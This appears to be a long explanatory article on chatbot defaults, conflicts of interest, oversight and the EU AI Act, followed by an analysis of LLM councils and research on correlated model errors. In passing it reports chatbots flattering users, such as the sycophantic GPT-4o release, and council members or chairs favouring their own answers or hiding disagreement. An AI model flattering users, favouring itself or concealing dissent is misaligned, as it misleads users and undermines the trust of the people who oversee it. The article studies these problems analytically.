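Meta's AI agent, Muse, carries out tasks for users for free. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta would then earn more when users buy from sellers who pay a larger cut. Users can discount a labelled ad, but recommendations from an agent that also does the shopping carry no such label unless Meta adds one.

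Subscriptions avoid some of these conflicts of interest but not all. A company that depends on renewals still wants people to enjoy talking to its chatbot, and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings pushed ChatGPT towards flattery almost a year before ChatGPT had ads. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That promise is useful, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

Google's record with cookies shows how far a company may go against its own interests. It imposed a protection that inconvenienced advertisers but abandoned one that would have deprived them of much of their data. The 2020 default broke many advertising functions even though Google depends on advertising revenue, but advertisers could restore them by relabelling their cookies. Chrome also had a setting to block third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people from site to site, but only 2% of the browsers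 in Chromium's 2019 data had it turned on. Google planned for years to remove these cookies for everyone, then dropped the plan in 2024.

### Are protective defaults paternalistic?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, defended them as "libertarian paternalism", which means encouraging people towards a good outcome while leaving them free to choose another. A company would be acting in this spirit if it made its chatbot less agreeable for the good of users who had never complained. It would also be overriding a preference, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot.

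Defenders of default settings often point out, correctly, that some default is unavoidable. A chatbot must have some tone, and the agreeable one is also a company's choice, made partly for profit. But this doesn't settle which tone a company should choose. The defence is also weaker for extra features, such as a second model that checks the chatbot's answers, because a chatbot can work without them.

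Being able to opt out is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Most people leave defaults alone, which is why both protective and harmful defaults are effective. If fewer than 1% of free users select a different model, a company can't infer that the rest have consented to the one they get. An opt-out protects people who care and know it exists, but the company still needs a good reason for the default it chooses for everyone else.

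Telling people about the default and its purpose would help. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate, and raises the question of whether such changes make defaults less effective. Any loss of effectiveness may be very small. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in forms about their end-of-life medical care, with one option already selected. Telling them that the researchers had chosen this default to influence them did little to weaken its effect.

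The paternalism objection is strongest against defaults that push people towards a conclusion, such as a chatbot that steers its users away from a political party its makers consider dangerous. It is weaker against a default that shows people the evidence on both sides or marks claims the chatbot couldn't verify, because users can still reach any conclusion they like. It doesn't apply when a default protects other people, as GitHub's sign-in requirement does. Protecting other people could also justify making it harder to spread a false rumour with a chatbot's help.

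### Who checks the companies?

Users can sometimes force a company to back down. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the old model for paying users within days because so many people protested. But people protest only about changes they notice and dislike, and these users wanted back a model known for flattery.

Companies also publish rules for themselves, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI presented a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026. It is based on five values, including honesty and human agency, and drops much of the older guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement where their instructions don't apply. This may well produce better behaviour in situations nobody foresaw, but outsiders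 will find it harder to tell when a model has broken a general value than when it has broken a specific rule. Even a specific rule guarantees little, since the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025. But the rule gave people a standard by which to call that release a failure. Similarly, xAI started publishing Grok's instructions after the May incident, so outsiders could read some of the instructions behind the July one.

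Independent evaluators can test what a chatbot does instead of relying on its maker's promises. The regular questioning that Velez and colleagues proposed would probably have caught Grok's changes. It would work less well on a chatbot with memory, because an auditor's new account may get different answers than an account with two years of history. Auditors would need volunteers willing to share real conversations, or access to the company's systems. Government testers such as AISI get such access largely through voluntary agreements, so a company with something to hide could refuse.

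The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators do not have to prove that the company meant to distort people's behaviour, only that the system does so. The ban could therefore cover a model that learned to manipulate people without its developer intending it.

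The other conditions are harder to meet. To show that someone would otherwise have decided differently, a regulator would usually need a comparison group, and only the company can easily create one. The significant-harm requirement fits a chatbot that talks a person into ruinous debt better than one that makes many buyers overpay slightly, though the Act refers to harm to groups, so a regulator might be able to add up the small losses. The Act's preamble states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation, which leaves companies plenty of room to make their ads more persuasive.

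## How does an LLM council work?

Many people already check one AI's answer by asking another, and an LLM council does this for them. The models that answer the question are called members. In many designs, another model, the chair, writes the final answer.

### Karpathy's program

LLM Council is a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in November 2025. He wanted several models' comments on a book he was reading, according to VentureBeat. He had AI write nearly all the code over a weekend and said he would not maintain it. The blog post *LLM Council* reproduces the code, which works in three stages:

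1. The program sends the user's question to four models at once: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. No member sees another's answer. If one fails to reply, the program carries on with the rest.
2. The program labels the answers Response A to Response D and sends them to the members for review. Each member writes what every answer does well and badly, and ends with a ranking from best to worst. The program then works out each answer's average rank.
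3. The program sends the answers and reviews to the chair, which is Gemini 3 Pro unless the user changes it. The chair's instructions are to combine them into a single accurate answer.

In the second stage, the code gives every member the full set of answers, and each member ranks its own along with the others. A design document for Nous, a toolkit for building AI agents, describes a copy of the program as working the same way, but VentureBeat reports that each model reviews the other models' answers. The labels are meant to stop members from favouring themselves, though a model might still recognise its own answer by its style.

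The program also never shuffles the answers. GPT-5.1 comes first in the program's list of models, so its answer is Response A for every reviewer and every question. If models tend to prefer the answer they read first, GPT-5.1 benefits each time.

### One question with four members

Suppose a user asks, "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" The answers and rankings in this example are invented, and each council member has the same letter as its answer.

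Member A explains at length that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Member B briefly recommends paracetamol without giving a reason. Member C gives a shorter version of A's warning but adds that the danger to the kidneys is greater for people who also take a diuretic (water tablet). Member D wrongly says that the two drugs don't affect each other.

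If $r_{ij}$ is the rank that member $i$ gives to answer $j$, and there are $n$ members, the average rank of answer $j$ is

$$\bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ij}.$$

A lower average is better.

| Reviewer | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Member B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Member C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Member D | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
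| Average rank | 1.75 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Average without the author's own vote | 2.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 4.00 |

Response A's average, for example, is (1 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.75. By this measure, A and C tie for first place, and B and D tie for last. The tie between B and D is misleading, because D matches B only by ranking itself first. The other three members all put D last. If each member's ranking of its own response is excluded, C is first and D is last.

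CheyX's *Ask 6 AIs the same question, free, and see which answers best* offers a free council in which six models mark one another's answers out of 100 without knowing which model wrote them. A model's mark for its own answer doesn't count. The council has no chair, and it shows the user the winning answer along with all the others and their scores.

In Karpathy's program, the chair receives the user's question, the four answers and the full text of the four reviews, but not the average ranks. The answers now carry the names of the models that wrote them, while the reviews still refer to "Response A" and "Response B", and the chair gets no key matching these labels to the models. It could work out the match, since the answers come in the same order as before. The default chair is also a member, so it sees its own answer with its name on it. The labels therefore offer some protection against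 favouritism in the ranking but none in the final answer.

A good chair would probably start from A's explanation, add C's warning about diuretics, and drop D's claim because three reviews had pointed out the mistake. The program doesn't ensure this. Under its instructions, the chair must consider the rankings and any disagreement, but it doesn't have to follow the rankings or report the disagreement. It could write a smooth answer without hinting to the user that one member had said the opposite.

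The user can see more than the chair can. Analytics Vidhya's *LLM Council*, a walkthrough of the program, shows a screen where users can open each member's answer, read the rankings, see the combined ranking and then read the chair's answer. Someone who read all of this would notice that D disagreed. But if people open the members' answers and rankings as rarely as they open the sources under Google's AI summaries, most will read only the chair's answer.

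The combined ranking can also be wrong if a member omits the heading it has to write above its ranking. The program looks for that heading and, if it is missing, uses the order in which the review mentions the answers, which will often just be alphabetical. This would mislead the user but not the chair, which reads the review rather than the combined ranking.

The program also handles follow-up questions poorly because it sends the members only the user's latest message. "What if I take it just once?" would reach them with no mention of ibuprofen or lisinopril. A council meant for everyday conversation would have to send each member the whole exchange.

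The models often ranked another model's answer above their own, which surprised Karpathy. When he used the program on book chapters, the members consistently rated GPT-5.1 highest and Claude lowest, but he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's shorter answers. VentureBeat suggests that the models may share a bias toward long answers. That is possible, but the evidence is one reader's opinion of one kind of task, and GPT-5.1 may also have gained from always being Response A. A high rank means that the members preferred an answer, which doesn't make it correct.

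### Other ways to combine answers

Many other designs keep the first stage, in which the members answer separately, and change what follows.

The simplest method is a majority vote. The program returns the most common answer, or the median if the answers are numbers. Ordinary code can do this, so there is no chair to favour its own answer or misread the others. But a vote needs answers that a program can match, such as a date, a sum or a choice from a list. If the user's question about ibuprofen became a vote between yes and no, C's warning about diuretics would be lost. A chair can keep a point that only one member made, whether the point is good or bad.

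In a debate, members read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Member A might add the warning about diuretics after reading C's answer, and D might withdraw its claim. But the members are no longer independent after the first round. If three of them come to agree with the fourth, they may have found its argument convincing or just gone along with its confident tone. A system that reports how many members agree should therefore give the count for their first answers as well as their last.

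Another design has one model write a draft and a second model review it. This takes fewer steps than a full council and suits long reports, because the reviewer can check each claim against its source. It isn't strictly a council, since only one model answers the question. The reviewer starts from the draft, so it is better placed to find unsupported sentences than flaws in the report's overall approach. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* quotes a commenter who warned that such systems work only if the two models fail in different ways.

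A council can also give the user the members' full reports side by side, with a summary of where they disagree. The user then makes the final judgement and can check the summary against the reports. This reduces the risk that a chair will hide a disagreement, but it takes much more reading. Users may also consult a council because they know too little to tell which report is right, and this format helps them least.

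Some designs split the chair's job in two. An analyst compares the answers and notes where they agree, where they contradict each other and what they leave out. A separate writer then turns these notes into an answer. Anyone who wants to know how the council reached its conclusion can read the notes, which show disagreements that the final answer may omit. The writer could be the chatbot the user already knows, so the tone of the answers need not change. But if the writer sees only the notes, it can't correct the analyst's misreading of a member's answer.

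A council can consist of one model playing several parts. The Nous document's example uses three copies of a small model and suggests giving them different instructions, such as those of an analyst, a sceptic and a creative thinker. This is cheap to run and may bring out different considerations, but the copies learned from the same data, so they are likely to make the same factual errors. Unlike Karpathy's design, the Nous design sends the average ranks to the chair.

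The last variant puts a question to many models, each under several phrasings, and measures how much the answers vary. Suppose a tenant wants to know the chance of getting a deposit back, and five models each answer four versions of the question. If the 20 estimates fall between 55% and 65%, the choice of model and wording made little difference. If they range from 20% to 80%, any single answer would have been misleadingly precise.

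The pattern within that spread can also help explain it. If each model gives much the same estimate every time but the models differ from one another, the choice of model matters most. If every model's estimate becomes more pessimistic when "Will I get my deposit back?" changes to "Is my landlord going to cheat me?", that suggests the models are repeating the tenant's suspicions, which is a form of sycophancy. Asking more models the same leading question would not reveal this. A narrow spread doesn't prove that an answer is right, because all the models could be wrong.

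Most of these ideas are older than Karpathy's program. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model debate their answers. In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues described a "mixture of agents", in which each layer of models works from the previous layer's answers and a final model merges the results. The same year, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Pat Verga and colleagues, proposed grading answers with a panel of smaller models instead of one large one. Karpathy's second stage resembles Verga's panel, and his chair resembles the final model in Wang's system.

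### Perplexity's and Microsoft's products

Two well-known companies sell products of this kind. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched Model Council in February 2026. In March, Microsoft added Critique and Council to Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant that writes long reports based on the web and the user's work documents.

| | Perplexity's Model Council | Microsoft's Critique | Microsoft's Council |
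|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, which the user can change | GPT writes and Claude reviews | GPT and Claude both write, and a judge model compares |
| Who can use it | Subscribers to Max ($200 a month) and Enterprise Max | People with a paid Copilot licence whose organisation has joined an early-access programme | The same people as for Critique |
| What the user sees | One answer that shows where the models agree and differ | One revised report | Two full reports and a summary |
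| On by default? | No | Apparently for about a month | No |

Perplexity's version is simpler than Karpathy's because the members don't rank one another. A "synthesizer" model acts as the chair, reading their answers and writing a combined one. *What is Model Council?*, a Perplexity help page by Castellano, lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as example members. Users can choose different models and have any of them reason for longer. Unlike Karpathy's chair, the synthesizer is supposed to show disagreements in the answer, so users don't have to open other pages to find them.

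The help page advises users to go ahead with confidence where the models agree and to look further where they differ. The advice about agreement is less safe, since models may agree because they share a mistake.

Model Council reaches few people. It works only on the web, and even subscribers have to select it from a menu for each search. Perplexity planned to extend it to its Pro plan, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*, but Pro still didn't include it in June, according to the help page.

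By August 2026, Perplexity had added a second version of its council to Computer, its agent for longer tasks. According to the company's description, reproduced in Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), the user picks between two and eight models and chooses how deeply they analyse the question, and Computer can turn the result into a report or a slide deck. In November, Perplexity also gave software developers an "ultra" setting that runs three agents on a task and merges their findings. Developers who choose it are asking for more effort and may not think of it as a council. A company could likewise add a council to an ordinary chatbot as part of a setting that people already understand.

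Microsoft's Critique uses the reviewed-draft design. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the first model plans the research, searches for sources and writes a draft. The second checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers everything the user asked for, and whether a precise citation supports each important claim. It then writes an improved version. Microsoft says the reviewer should not become a second author, but a model that rewrites a report has considerable power over it. Microsoft expects to let the two models swap roles in future, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*.

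Council leaves more of the work to the user. GPT and Claude each research the question and write a complete report independently. A judge model then writes what Microsoft calls a cover letter, which sets out where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. The judge doesn't merge the reports, so the user can read both in full.

Critique is the closest thing so far to a default council, but it probably did not stay a default for long. In the March announcement, Microsoft described it as "the default experience in Researcher". It ran whenever the model menu was set to "Auto", which should already be selected, according to Microsoft's early April help page, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. So people who changed nothing got a report that a second company's model had reviewed.

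The original version of Microsoft's customer notice *MC1265765* (2026) also tied Critique to Auto. On 29 April, Microsoft revised the notice to state that Critique runs when the user selects "Critique". By June, Microsoft's help page told users to choose it from the menu. None of these pages explains the change or states outright that Critique no longer ran by default, but the new instructions strongly suggest it.

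Even in that first month, most Copilot users would not have had Critique. To get it, a user's organisation had to belong to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and pay for a Copilot licence. An administrator also had to allow Anthropic's models. Neither Critique nor Council had its own switch, so an organisation that allowed Claude to write reports got both. The user's default therefore depended on the employer's decision.

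Microsoft plans to release both features more widely in December 2026, according to the entries for Critique (*RM558538*, 2026) and Council (*RM553213*, 2026) in its public list of planned changes. Council was delayed from July. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that Claude will be on by default in Copilot from 9 December. If that applies to Researcher, people will be able to use Critique without an administrator acting first, but they may still have to select it themselves.

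## How independent are different models' errors?

A council can only correct a mistake if some of its members don't make it. The classic argument that a group will correct its members' mistakes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and the voters err independently, so knowing that one is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. If $p$ is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

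Take three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which happens with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

If three voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. This cuts the error rate almost in half, from 20% to 10.4%. With five such voters, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%. But if all three voters make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single voter.

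Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that real jurors all hear the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors won't help. Language models that learned from overlapping data are in a similar position. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Such a tension likely arises among language models partly because companies adopt whatever data and methods work best, which makes their models both better and more alike.

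### The effective number of votes

When models' errors are partly correlated, a panel of models is worth more than one independent vote but fewer than its number of members. Researchers calculate how many votes it is worth using a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Surveys have the same problem because ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers would.

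For each model, write down a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. The correlation between two models' lists is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they get exactly the same questions wrong. The effective number of votes is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\phi$ is the average correlation over all pairs of them. The formula comes from asking how much an average fluctuates. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one list, the average of $n$ independent lists has variance $\sigma^2/n$, while the average of $k$ correlated lists has variance $\sigma^2(1 + (k-1)\phi)/k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives $n_{\text{eff}}$.

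Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. At that level, extra models soon stop helping.

| Models on the panel | Effective number of votes at $\phi = 0.391$ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 2.6 |

However many models are added, a group whose errors have correlation $\phi$ is equivalent to at most $1/\phi$ independent models. At this correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. If the errors of the four models in Karpathy's council were equally correlated, the council would be equivalent to 1.8 independent models.

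### Kohli's panel of nine models

AI developers often use panels of models to grade other models' answers, and Kohli studied how much information such a panel provides. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in which 100 people had already answered each question. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Kohli counted the most popular human answer as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key, the models chose the better of two chatbot responses.

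Kohli then simulated a panel with independent errors. Each simulated model made the same kinds of mistakes as the real model it was based on, at the same rate on questions of similar difficulty, but its mistakes were unrelated to the other models' mistakes.

| Test | Majority vote of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent panel | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
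| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The vote fell 7 to 22 points short of what independent models would have achieved. It beat the best single model only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be chance. But this comparison favours the single model, because Kohli could only identify the best one by looking at the answers. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote was 4.5 points better than a model picked at random. A council may therefore help someone who doesn't know which model to trust, even if it adds little for someone who does.

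Kohli could not fix the problem by changing the prompts or how the panel counted votes. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate models more weight, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each model's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap. Dropping a model often helped. For example, removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

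All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions and were right on 90.9% of them, so anyone who followed Perplexity's advice to trust agreement would have been wrong on about one in eleven. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Agreement was still a useful sign of accuracy, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the questions where at least one model dissented.

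Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because on the first three tests a model is "wrong" when it disagrees with most people about how to read a sentence. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI questions. Of the 51, 36 were in the third of questions that people disagreed about most, and for 22, fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors. The panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and its figure was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

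Kohli's exact figures, published in May 2026, may not hold for newer models that write long answers to users' questions. Several of the models tested were already old by then, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024, and the tests required a one-word or one-letter verdict.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

A much broader study suggests that models outside Kohli's panel share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, which covered 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly used ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared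 with 13% by chance.

Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only slightly more often than models from different companies, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. That is a bad sign for councils, because their designers naturally want the most accurate models.

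However, comparing models' agreement with random choice can overstate how much their errors have in common. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so two models could pick the same one without having learned the same misconception. And if the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will all be marked wrong for the same answer, which could make them look more alike than they are.

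In Kohli's data, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60), and Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest (0.16). When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. Choosing council members from different companies is therefore a poor way to get independent errors.

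A reduction in correlation may also do less good than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. If the first model accepts a share $p_1$ of false claims and the second a share $p_2$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For example, if each model accepts 20% of false claims and $\phi$ is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing the second model with one from another family might reduce $\phi$ to 0.26 and the overlap to 8.2%. Replacing it with one that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce the overlap to 6.3%, even if $\phi$ stayed at 0.36.

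Gorbett and colleagues found a similar drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families. They tested 15 downloadable models, using a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to judge whether it accepted a claim. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

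### How often is every model wrong?

Pairwise correlations leave out information that matters a great deal for a council. In this invented example, three models answer four yes-or-no questions under two scenarios.

| Question | Models that are wrong in scenario 1 | Models that are wrong in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

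In both scenarios, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on one. The correlations are therefore zero in both, and the formula gives three effective votes. Yet the majority is right on one question out of four in scenario 1 and on three out of four in scenario 2. The effective number of votes is a useful summary of how much the models' errors overlap, but it can't predict exactly how accurate their majority vote will be.

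In scenario 2, all three models are wrong on the first question, so choosing among their answers can't produce a correct one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the rate of such failures $\beta$. Any method that ends by picking one member's answer can be right at most $1 - \beta$ of the time. A chair that writes a new answer could exceed this limit, but only by correctly answering questions that every member got wrong.

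Chen measured $\beta$ for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, which suggests that all models fail some problems for a common reason that pairwise correlations don't capture. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same five.

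Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without a list of possible answers. Every model got 10 of the questions (12.7%) wrong without the list, but there were no questions that they all got wrong with it. When there are only a few options, at least one of many models will probably pick the right one, if only by luck. People rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so the 12.7% figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

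These rates are based on few failures, so the true rate for the mathematics problems could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. The rate would be higher for a real council of four models, because four models all fail on the same problem at least as often as all 67 do.

The best single model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, but 94.8% were solved by at least one model, so always picking the right model would have added 11.2 percentage points. It is hard to know which model to believe, though. On an easier set of questions, Chen tried four ways of predicting from the question alone which model would get it right, and none reliably did better than always using the best single model.

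### Plain votes against the best single model

A majority vote often does worse than the group's best model because weaker models outvote it. Chen compared the majority vote of every trio from 15 models with that trio's best model. On average, the vote scored about 2 points lower on easier questions and 10 points lower on harder ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a professional field. They tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

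Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that reliability has to come from better models or authoritative sources, not from consensus. Their pool included some very weak models. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the vote scored almost 10 points above that average and beat 11 of them. A few of the shared failures also came from flaws in the test, such as questions that referred to a document the models had not received.

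Results in medicine and bioengineering are a little better for voting. In the medical test in *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%, a difference that could be chance, but the vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best possible committee of four reached 89.4%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), the best five-model vote got 92.5% of 359 bioengineering questions right, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. In both cases, the researchers found the winning committee by trying every combination on the questions used to score it, so a committee chosen in advance would probably score lower.

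Surprisingly, the best committee in *BioEVAL* included a tiny model with 0.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A weak model can help a committee if it is right where the strong ones are wrong. But this one may just have been lucky on those 359 questions, and a designer couldn't safely tell which without testing the committee on new questions.

### Choosing members that differ

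Voting works better when the models are about equally accurate. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three of them with votes among three answers from the best single model. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested this on a larger scale with teams drawn from 15 models that anyone can download. Each team produced about 40 answers to every question, and single models were given the same number of attempts. Among 586 teams of strong, well-matched models, 92% were more accurate than their best member. The average improvement was only 1.3%, but the best member's score already included the gain from voting among its own answers.

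A designer could also look for models that differ in how they produce text, as Tieman and Markou (2026) did in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Their method uses file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two models' answers share patterns, they take up less space when compressed together than separately. To avoid measuring only length or the mix of characters, Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled and subtracted what that explained.

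They applied this measure to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and picked the most diverse teams of five. They then compared these teams with others of equal ability on ten unrelated sets of questions. Under a majority vote, the diverse teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. The diverse teams also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three members agreed, so the team gave no answer.

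Removing one wrong answer in ten is a modest gain, but it requires no extra models and no answer key, since the prompts used to choose the team were unrelated to the test. Requiring four of the five members to agree did not increase the advantage. Under that rule, the diverse teams answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. Tieman and Markou suspect the gains are small because today's models are not very diverse.

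### Disagreement as a warning

Even when a vote among models does not improve the answer, how they split can help a user decide whether to trust it. If two models give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, however correlated their errors are. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may both be right or may have made the same mistake.

Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 20 wrong. The table shows how the results change with the correlation between their errors. The middle column uses a correlation slightly below Kohli's average.

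| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.375 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 | 80 |
| The models disagree | 32 | 20 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that the first model is wrong when they disagree | 50% | 50% | They never disagree |
| Chance that it is wrong when they agree | 6% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Share of its mistakes that disagreement exposes | 80% | 50% | 0% |

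With a correlation of 0.375, a disagreement is as strong a warning as it would be with independent errors. In both cases, the first model's answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% overall. But correlation makes disagreements rarer, so more of the errors occur when the models agree. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be with independent errors, though it still lowers the chance of error from 20% to 12.5%.

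The last row of the table is the chance that a check reveals a mistake, which is $d$ in the earlier rule for deciding when an answer is worth checking. A second opinion from another AI is quick to get, but here it would miss half of the first AI's errors. Disagreement between Gorbett and colleagues' classifiers exposed slightly fewer, about 40% of the more accurate one's mistakes.

A council can do more than note whether its members agree. Till and colleagues sorted each team's answers into groups that meant the same thing and calculated

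$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$. This quantity, called entropy, is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they scatter. Researchers already used it to detect guesswork by a single model, but that fails when a model invents the same falsehood every time. Other models are less likely to invent the same one. In 92% of the strong, well-matched teams, entropy across the team picked out wrong answers better than entropy within any one member. The average improvement was 1.8% over the best member and 5.6% over a typical one.

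The second model can check the first model's answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which the second model reads the answer and calculates how probable its words are. If the probability is very low, the system can send the question to a stronger model or a person, or decline to answer. Most questions would then need only one full answer, and the method can catch errors that the first model makes with complete confidence.

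Such warnings fail in the opposite way when one member has information that the others lack. Till and colleagues point out that models that share a mistake can outvote a lone expert on a specialised topic. The vote doesn't show users whether a dissenting answer came from the best-informed member or the least informed.

Warnings can also be too frequent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often good, independent advisers would disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent on 61% of questions. The three voters at the start of this section would disagree on 48% of questions. If a council displayed the same warning for every disagreement, people would soon learn to ignore it.

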